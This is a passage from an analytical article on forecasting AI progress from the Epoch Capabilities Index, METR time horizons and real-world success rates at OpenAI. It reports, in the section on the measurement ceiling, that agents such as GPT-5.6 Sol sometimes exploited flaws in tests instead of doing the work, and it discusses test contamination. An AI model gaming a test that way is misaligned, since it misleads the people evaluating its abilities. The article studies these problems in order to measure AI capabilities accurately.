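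points a year, almost exactly the observed rate.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The 6.5 has to come from ECI scores, because nothing else is measured in ECI points. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency can come from them too. For example, the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found is the part of the rise in scores that growing compute does not explain. Adding that part back to the effect of compute reproduces the original rise, whatever its true causes were. The threefold efficiency gain in the 11.25 comes from older data on text prediction, so this check is only partly circular. But published estimates run from 1.6-fold to 20-fold, and 3 happens to give the right answer. With 1.6 the result would be 11.6 points a year, and with 10 it would be 23.6.

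The rule fails in the earlier period, which is a better test. Training compute grew 4-fold a year, which should have added 9 points a year (6.5 × ln 4) even without gains in efficiency. The best models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. The gain from multiplying compute by a given factor therefore seems to depend on how developers use the compute, so forecasters can't treat 6.5 as a constant.

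### How fast hard benchmarks fell

Some of the benchmarks that researchers built to last have saturated within months.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 17.6% (November 2025) | 52.9% (December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a score of 5% on these problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98%. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that OpenAI tripled its score on them between two models released four weeks apart.

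Steady progress in capability is enough to produce such leaps in test scores, on one benchmark after another. In the formula behind the ECI, a model's score stays near zero while its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, climbs steeply as it passes that level, and flattens near 100%. Between the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the ECI rose by less than 4 points.

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays simple games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of them. GPT-6 Astra has two scores from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard harness discards the model's reasoning after each move, so that models from different companies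 face the same conditions. Astra scored higher with a second harness that let it keep its reasoning between moves. The lower score is the one to compare with the 0.5% from March. The higher one is closer to what the model can do when its developer sets it up well, so it is more useful for forecasting what AI will be able to do. Since changing the harness raised the score by 37 points without any change to the model, part of a benchmark trend can come from better harnesses.

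### Leaked answers, faulty questions and the choice of tests

A test is contaminated when its problems or answers were in a model's training data, which can let the model score well from memory. In February 2026, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems, found that leading models had been trained on some of them. Testing models on newer problems can help expose contamination. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software, but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Contamination could explain the drop, but the new problems may also be harder.

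Faulty questions usually push scores down. OpenAI's auditors examined 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4%, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the full set, so a perfect programmer could score as low as 84%, and a forecaster could mistake the test's flaws for a limit of AI. Epoch AI's corrected version of FrontierMath, released in June 2026, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems and left 43 in Tier 4 instead of 50. The rise from 5% to 98% was therefore measured on two slightly different tests, but the correction can explain at most a small part of it.

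When a model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, one or two bad questions can noticeably change its estimated capability in an index like the ECI. This is because, by the formula above, going from 98% to 99% takes as much added capability as going from 50% to 67%. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to nearly half a year of progress at the current rate.

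The choice of which abilities to test is a more serious problem for forecasts. Epoch AI warns that its evidence for faster progress comes mainly from programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hardest on these subjects, where computers can check the answers, and progress may be slower elsewhere. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, on which models struggled to learn from experience. An index with many such tests would probably have risen more slowly. The choice of tests also affects rankings on existing indexes. As noze points out, Astra was fourth on one version of the Intelligence Index by the company Artificial Analysis. It shared first place on version 4.3, which the company introduced in September 2026.

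### No score on the index means AGI

If none of these problems mattered and the ECI kept rising at 14 points a year, it would reach about 223 in September 2030. If the rate fell back to 6 points a year, it would reach 191. A forecaster can't tell from either score whether AGI will have arrived, because no evidence ties any score to the ability to do all cognitive work. A score of 223 would mean only that the best model was 56 points ahead of Astra, a bit more than three times the gap between GPT-5 and Astra.

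Putting human experts on the same scale would not solve this. People who easily solve the games in ARC-AGI-3 would solve few if any problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, so a person's score would depend on the choice of tests far more than a model's does. Waiting until models saturate every benchmark would not help either, because the ECI of a model that got everything right on every existing test would be limited only by the difficulty of those tests. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, cautioned after Astra's result that a full score does not prove AGI, since the benchmark's games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world.

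There is strong evidence that benchmark scores will keep rising until 2028, since they rose under both the old trend and the new one. The evidence only partly supports a rate of about 14 points a year over that time. The current trend is two years old and predicted Astra's score well, but extrapolating the previous trend in early 2024 would have forecast less than half the progress that followed. The evidence for any AGI date based on the ECI is weak, because the ECI score that would correspond to AGI is unknown and the record at the present rate is too short for a long forecast.

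## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

A time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a forecaster can picture what a higher value would involve. That makes it attractive for forecasting when agents will do a programmer's job. But time horizons are only as reliable as the human completion times they are based on, and METR has measured few of those for long tasks.

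### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method with a set of 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The remaining seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems. A program scores every task.

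METR then hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to measure how long each task takes people. It gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person took one hour and another took four, the length is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. Where METR has no usable measurement, it uses an expert's estimate.

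Next, an agent attempts each task several times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the decline:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success, $t$ is how long the task takes people, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The chance is 80% when $(t/h)^{\beta}$ equals 1/4. If $\beta$ is 0.86, $t$ is then a fifth of $h$, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours.

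Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic axis and fits a straight line. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted worse. METR calculates each horizon without using the release date, so the method does not build in this exponential growth.

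A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent with this horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on 12-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures therefore come from particular tasks that the agent can't do, even if it is run again.

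### From four minutes to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
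| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which recalculated the series in January with an enlarged set of 228 tasks. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent values, so the recent rows are up to 20% too high. Anthropic's figure of an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 is above METR's estimate but within METR's interval.

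METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a revised set of tests. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand and rounded, so they are only a rough check on forecasts made from the older data.

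### The fitting window decides the date

A forecaster in February 2026 could start from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. A working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4. METR's data support several doubling times.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
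| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | April 2028 | April 2030 |

Every row uses the same starting point and method, yet the dates for the working year span 29 months. The dates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR fitted the models since 2024 on the original 170 tasks, the doubling time was 109 days instead of 89, which would move the working year from November 2027 to April 2028. Published error bands do not always include this uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend to the same working month and year, with bands that cover the choice of models but not of tasks.

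The slow rate has underestimated progress since METR published it. Starting from Claude Sonnet 3.7's 60 minutes in February 2025, it predicts 3.2 hours for February 2026. METR measured 12 hours, and even the lower end of the interval is 5. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, also underestimated progress. In January 2026, she wrote that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March, she already considered these numbers much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If Astra's horizon is about a working week, it was at the top of her range with almost four months of the year left.

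Astra also allows a test of the three rates. Extrapolating from 12 hours in February, they predict 62, 36 and 24 hours for Astra's release in September. A working week is 40 hours, which is closest to the 36 hours predicted by the 131-day rate. The comparison is loose because the revised tasks may also have changed the value for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 207-day rate's prediction is again too low.

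The faster fits still warrant caution. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

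The leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so some of the apparent speed-up since 2023 may come from the tasks. The easy stretch can't explain the later rise from 60 minutes to 12 hours, which took place entirely above it. That rise amounts to 3.6 doublings in a little over eleven months, or one every 97 days. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

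### Reliability and much longer tasks

Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 50% horizons are four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, with nearly the same doubling time for both (204 and 207 days). If the gap stays at fivefold, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does, which is 7 months later at the fast rate and 16 at the slow one. But the gap may be growing. METR puts the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. A tenfold gap would mean a delay of 10 to 23 months.

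The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard, and it makes the chance of success

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Under this model, an agent with a 12-hour horizon completes half of all 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. It does much better on shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, so the same agent completes 80% of tasks that take just under 4 hours.

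METR's measured gap is wider than that, which suggests that the hazard falls as a task goes on. A Weibull curve, common in studies of how long machines last, allows for this with one more parameter:

$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^{k}}$$

This is Ord's model if $k$ is 1, but if $k$ is below 1, the risk per minute is highest at the start. A fivefold gap between the two horizons requires a $k$ of 0.70, and the tenfold gap for Claude Opus 4.6 requires a $k$ of about 0.5. The table compares what the curves imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, assuming a fivefold gap for the Weibull and logistic curves.

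| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 167-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 1 in 15,000 |
| Weibull, falling hazard | 2.4 hours | 2 minutes | 1 in 84 |
| METR's logistic curve | 2.4 hours | 3.5 minutes | 1 in 11 |

All three agree at 12 hours, but their predictions for a month-long task differ by a factor of more than a thousand. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, agents will occasionally succeed at very long tasks much sooner than under Ord's model, but they will reach near-perfect reliability later. A company that can check the results and discard the failures might use such an agent on month-long projects well before the agent's 50% horizon reaches a month, while a company that needs 99% reliability would have to limit it to tasks of a few minutes.

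A falling hazard may mean that agents become more careful as they work, but it can also arise because agents can do only some of the long tasks. Agents that can't do a task fail early, so those still going after several hours mostly have a task they can do. GPT-5's pattern of always passing some tasks and always failing others fits this explanation. The pattern also means that a forecast for a particular kind of long project needs results on similar projects, because the average over METR's tasks may be far off.

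### The measurement ceiling

Saturation affects METR's tests too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the January set "nearly saturated". The set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which is why the upper end of its interval is 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

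The width of that interval affects a forecast about as much as some choices of fitting window do. With a doubling time of 131 days, a forecast that starts at 66 hours reaches any longer task length 16 months earlier than one that starts at 5 hours. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours on the January tasks unreliable.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon. If METR happened to choose easy tasks, every model would look better and the line would move up without getting steeper. The slope is less reliable when the horizons of old and new models depend on different tasks. The horizon of Claude Sonnet 3.7 depends mainly on tasks of around an hour, many of which people have timed, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 depends on long tasks whose human times are mostly guesses. If those guesses were double the true times, the true horizon of Claude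 Opus 4.6 would be about 6 hours, and the doubling time since Claude Sonnet 3.7 would be 134 days instead of 97.

Cheating is a separate problem that longer tasks do not solve. METR searches for runs in which an agent exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work, and human reviewers decide how to score them. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The highest value is 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which is between 13 months and more than two and a half years of progress at the rates in the table of dates.

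METR considers none of the three values robust. Counting cheating as success doesn't measure whether the agent could do the job. Leaving out the runs with cheating probably gives too high a value, since cheating helps an agent most on tasks it can't solve honestly. Counting those runs as failures gives a lower, safer estimate, though the agent might have solved some of the tasks honestly.

### Clean tasks and hired experts

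Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that even a precise measurement would reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR's own list of differences from real work supports it. A program must be able to score the result, which leaves little room for judgement. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the task.

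METR concedes most of this. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work and has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks part of it. But it still defends the trend. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on messy and clean ones. This evidence is useful but addresses only part of Witkin's objection, because even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically.

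In its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These early results don't establish a trend, so nobody can yet tell whether judgement improves as fast as coding from a lower starting point, or more slowly. Success rates also look lower in companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents at OpenAI completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026.

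Witkin also complains that the human times come from a very small and biased group of METR's peers. Kwa and colleagues had more than 800 timed attempts, but 249 were on tasks that take seconds. The participants averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR replies that they are skilled professionals. It accepts that they come to each task without context, as a new hire or freelancer would, and that its times therefore probably overestimate how long an expert needs in a familiar job.

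An experiment on METR's software shows how large this effect can be. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers to fix problems in the code, and the agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied everywhere, Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would correspond to work that takes an experienced employee 40 minutes to 2.4 hours. The doubling time would stay the same, but the date when AI can complete tasks that take such an employee a working month would be 7 to 12 months later at the fast rate and 16 to 28 months later at the slow one.

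### The 50% bar and the limits of software

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. METR answers that the trend at 80% is nearly the same and that it expects similar trends at higher rates. It does not report a 99% horizon because this would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at METR's two collections of longer tasks, although some may simply have given up. A 50% success rate is therefore a reasonable standard for comparing agents with contractors on unfamiliar work, but Marcus is right that it is little help in judging when a company could leave an agent unsupervised.

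He also objects that the tasks cover only software. METR agrees that its main series can't support claims about other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other tests, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. Much of that data is less reliable than the software data. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a one-month horizon in software could coincide with a horizon of an hour or less elsewhere.

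Tasks that take a working year are also hard to find and time, even within software. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. A year-long task has to be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals the next fault. Companies usually divide projects of that size among several people, so it is unclear how many real tasks of this length exist or how METR would time them. The horizon an automated coder would need is just as unclear, as Kokotajlo's changing estimates showed.

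### If computing power grows more slowly

All of these dates assume the inputs behind the trend keep growing as before. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modelled what would happen if compute grew more slowly. In their model, developers need compute both to train models and to find better algorithms, so slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. The growth rate of the time horizon then changes in proportion to the growth rate of compute.

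As a rough calculation from Todd's estimate for chip production, if compute grew 56% a year from 2029 instead of 4-fold, it would double about a third as often (ln 1.56 ÷ ln 4 = 0.32). If growth in task length slowed in proportion, a doubling time of 207 days would lengthen to about 645 days, and one of 89 days to about 277.

At the two faster rates, models would reach a horizon of one working year before January 2029, so a slowdown starting then would not delay it. At the slow rate, the horizon would be only about 420 hours by then, and the slowdown would push the working-year horizon from April 2030 to around the end of 2032. Compute limits therefore matter for this milestone mainly if progress is already slow.

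Strict proportionality is probably too pessimistic over short periods, as GPT-5's progress without a larger training run suggests. The model also assumes no self-sustaining acceleration, so it can't be used to test whether AI systems doing AI research would make up for scarce chips.

There is strong evidence that time horizons on well-specified software tasks will keep doubling at least every seven months until 2028. The data go back to 2019, and growth has been faster than that with recent models. The evidence partly supports a 50% horizon of one working month by mid-2028. Doubling every seven months would be fast enough to reach it, but METR has little reliable data near that length. The evidence for when the horizon will reach a working year is weak. The measured rates give dates from late 2027 to 2030 even without a compute slowdown, and nobody has established what a year-long task would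 be or how long people would take to complete it.

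## Checking test results against real work

To fix a bug in a benchmark task, a coding agent only has to pass an automated check. An employee fixing the same bug also has to follow the project's conventions, avoid breaking things that no test covers, and persuade a colleague to accept the change. Benchmarks leave most of this out, so a high score can overstate how much useful work a model would do in a company.

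Besides being scored automatically, METR's tests involve no colleagues and rarely penalize mistakes. On the job, an agent often has to find out what a vague request meant. In a test, it can try a risky change and start again if it fails, which it can't do with a customer's only copy of a database. Lee adds that people in real workplaces sometimes don't know which task needs doing, change their goals halfway through, and disagree about whether the result is good.

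Missing context also matters, because a benchmark task includes all the information the agent needs, while a real request often relies on things the staff know but haven't written down.

These reasons don't show how large the overstatement is. To measure it, forecasters need a quantity that can be measured both in the test and on the job, such as the 80% time horizon. They can then project it from the benchmark trend and compare the projection with the value measured at work. Companies published almost no suitable data before September 2026, so the earlier evidence comes mainly from studies in which experts judged finished work.

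### What experts accept

In the simplest of these studies, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers review AI-written bug fixes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. They would have rejected about half of the fixes, even after METR accounted for maintainers also rejecting some human-written fixes. But the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human developer would, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on their ability.

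OpenAI's GDPval extends expert judgement to many other occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in fields from finance to law and retail, designed tasks that take an expert four to seven hours. AI models and other experts then did the tasks, and a third group compared the results without knowing which came from AI. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* reports that human experts won narrowly in the first round, in autumn 2025, and that models lost mostly because they formatted their work poorly or didn't follow instructions exactly. It predicted that the next generation of models would win. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on 71% of tasks, and that GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, did so on 83%.

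Blind grading by experts removes the problem of automatic scoring, but the tasks are still self-contained. One Useful Thing also stresses that a job is made up of many tasks. Its example is a professor, who teaches, advises students and sits on committees, so an AI that writes the annual report changes the job without replacing it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praises GDPval's realism but considers building complex benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to forecast job automation.

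AI agents did much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced in October 2025, than on GDPval. The index has 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in areas such as architecture, video and game design. Human graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. That result is a year old and is weak evidence about current agents, but models at the time were already close to experts on GDPval. Part of the difference comes from the kind of work, since many freelance projects involve 3D models, audio or video. The Remote Labor Index also requires a complete project, which creates more chances for a single flaw to make the work unacceptable.

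Open-ended research is another weak point. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a small test in which agents wrote two papers on researchers' own unpublished questions, and the researchers rejected both.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's disclosures, which began in September 2026, cover work its researchers actually gave to agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. These probably include many open-ended tasks, so the published success rates may be too high for the work as a whole.

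The November update reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, twice the rate in March. In the September data, covering January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs a single correction may still save a researcher most of a day, so the success rate without help understates how useful agents are, but it is the right measure for forecasting when they could work without people.

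The rates vary widely by kind of work. The figures for technical questions and training environments come from a report on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rest come from OpenAI.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
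| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models | 25% |

Coding is at the bottom of this table, although it is what agents appear to do best on benchmarks. Software that serves models to millions of users is large, specialised and easy to break, so it has most of the features that benchmarks leave out. Work that looks finished can also need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

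In March 2026, GPT-5.4 matched or beat experts on 83% of GDPval tasks, while agents at OpenAI completed 13% of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks. GDPval tasks are about the same length. The two percentages measure different things in different fields, but a forecaster who had only the GDPval result would have badly overestimated the share of research tasks the agents completed.

### Naam's comparison

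Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, had already questioned forecasts of rapid self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In November, he converted the company data into time horizons in *The Real World vs the Graphs* and compared them with the forecasts. The 80% horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which had published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model.

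Naam's projection from benchmarks combines METR's time horizons with the ECI. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index, and it had reached 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. A newer model's ECI score can therefore be used to estimate its horizon even if METR has not measured it. Naam finds that such estimates are 33 times the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times at Google, which implies benchmark horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google. The original AI 2027 scenario predicted that agents would by now complete tasks of several months, which was too high by a factor of more than 100.

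He also argues that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than either forecast predicted. Google has published figures for only one period, so its data can't show a trend.

Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the tools an agent depends on can fail. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for this, so the unadjusted horizon is shorter than 16 minutes.

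Much of the remaining gap could come from how METR and OpenAI count human time. METR times people who are new to the code, and in its experiment they took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their own systems, adjusting for that difference shrinks the gap from 33-fold to about 2- to 7-fold. Naam acknowledges the effect but puts it at up to 10-fold. He also notes that the AI Futures Project had expected a gap between benchmark and real-world times. The project has since revised its forecasts, so the 100-fold error applies to a scenario it no longer uses as its forecast.

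The benchmark side of the comparison is uncertain because its time horizon is inferred from ECI scores, at task lengths where METR has few reliable human times. A twofold error in that horizon would change the 33-fold gap with OpenAI's data by the same factor, but only a far larger error would remove the gap.

### Does the gap widen?

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's second claim. The calculation below assumes the two groups of tasks take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. For each month, it draws METR's logistic curve through the two success rates.

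| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly grew, which agrees with Naam. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of five months. This growth is slower than the most recent benchmark trends but faster than METR's original doubling time of seven months. Over the same period, the 50% horizon on METR's tests went from 12 hours to roughly a working week. The gap between the two 50% horizons grew from about 14-fold to 18-fold, but the data are too rough for such a small change to mean much.

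The 50% and 80% horizons diverge because success rates rose proportionally more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This flattened the curve of success rate against task length, which moved the 80% point further below the 50% point. Agents became able to do many more long tasks but did not become much more dependable on short ones.

The 80% estimate is fragile because it is far below two hours, outside the range of the two groups. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would barely change. Naam's estimate deserves more weight than this one because he uses the full charts, which include more months and task lengths. But his claim of a widening gap still depends on the 80% threshold.

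Agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the tasks in each group were equally hard in both months, we can infer without fitting a curve that the length of task agents completed 23% of the time more than doubled in those seven months.

OpenAI found that researchers increasingly delegated higher-level and longer tasks, so the tasks within each group may also have become harder. If they did, agents improved more than the success rates suggest, and the gap may not have widened even at 80%.

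The mix of tasks could also have become easier. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the gain. This is worth taking seriously because, according to the September report, agent use increased notably between January and August for technical help and for monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the earlier table. For example, if agents succeed at 75% of these tasks and 30% of all others, an increase in the easier tasks' share from a fifth to two fifths would raise the overall success rate from 39% to 48% without any improvement in the agents.

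Nobody can tell from the published totals which effect was larger. So far, the article has come up more in general arguments about AI than in technical ones. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites it against a critic who inferred very short timelines from METR's horizons, the ECI and similar measures. That exchange is about whether to trust such graphs at all and doesn't address the changing mix of tasks.

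### Slow adoption or missing ability

Data from the wider economy also show less change than benchmarks would suggest. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but only 37% of all companies reported any effect on operating profit. The lack of a profit effect at most companies is weak evidence that agents can't do the work, because a company may also see no effect if it has only just bought them, has not reorganised around them or has passed the savings on to customers.

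Software developers adopted AI early, so delay explains less in their case. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (summarised by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only one step towards a product. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find users. If those steps take as long as before, faster coding leads mainly to more code waiting for the next step.

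Slow adoption can hardly explain the gap at OpenAI, which helps separate the two explanations. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers would rather have worked with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, as Infobae reports. Yet even these enthusiastic researchers, with early access to the best models, found that agents failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks. The gap must come from the agents' abilities, or from requests and tools that don't suit them.

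Limited ability and slow adoption both hold back the use of AI across the economy, so a forecaster should add a delay for adoption to any delay for ability. Delays in ability matter more for the later steps from chatbots to superintelligence, because an AI company that had an agent able to do its research would not wait years to use it.

### A constant delay

If performance on real work stays a constant factor below the benchmark trend, the gap only delays when real work reaches a given level. An 18-fold gap is 4.2 doublings, which is a delay of about a year and a half at a doubling time of 131 days, or almost two and a half years at the older doubling time of 207 days.

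The best support for this reading is METR's finding that agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Todd infers that AI is still on track to handle messy work but will take longer. He points out that none of METR's tasks were as messy as novel research, the work that forecasts of self-improving AI depend on. The growth of the 50% horizon at OpenAI fits a constant delay about equally well.

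Under the other reading, AI companies train models on work that computers can check, and less of the improvement carries over to work that they can't. The slow growth of the 80% horizon and the low success rate on specialised code both support this. METR's study of maintainers also found that acceptance improved more slowly than test scores, though METR regards that result as only suggestive. If this continues, adding a fixed delay to a benchmark forecast won't correct it, because each doubling in the test adds less than a doubling at work.

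The choice greatly affects long forecasts. The next table extends the October horizons calculated above to 167 hours, the length of a working month as METR counts it.

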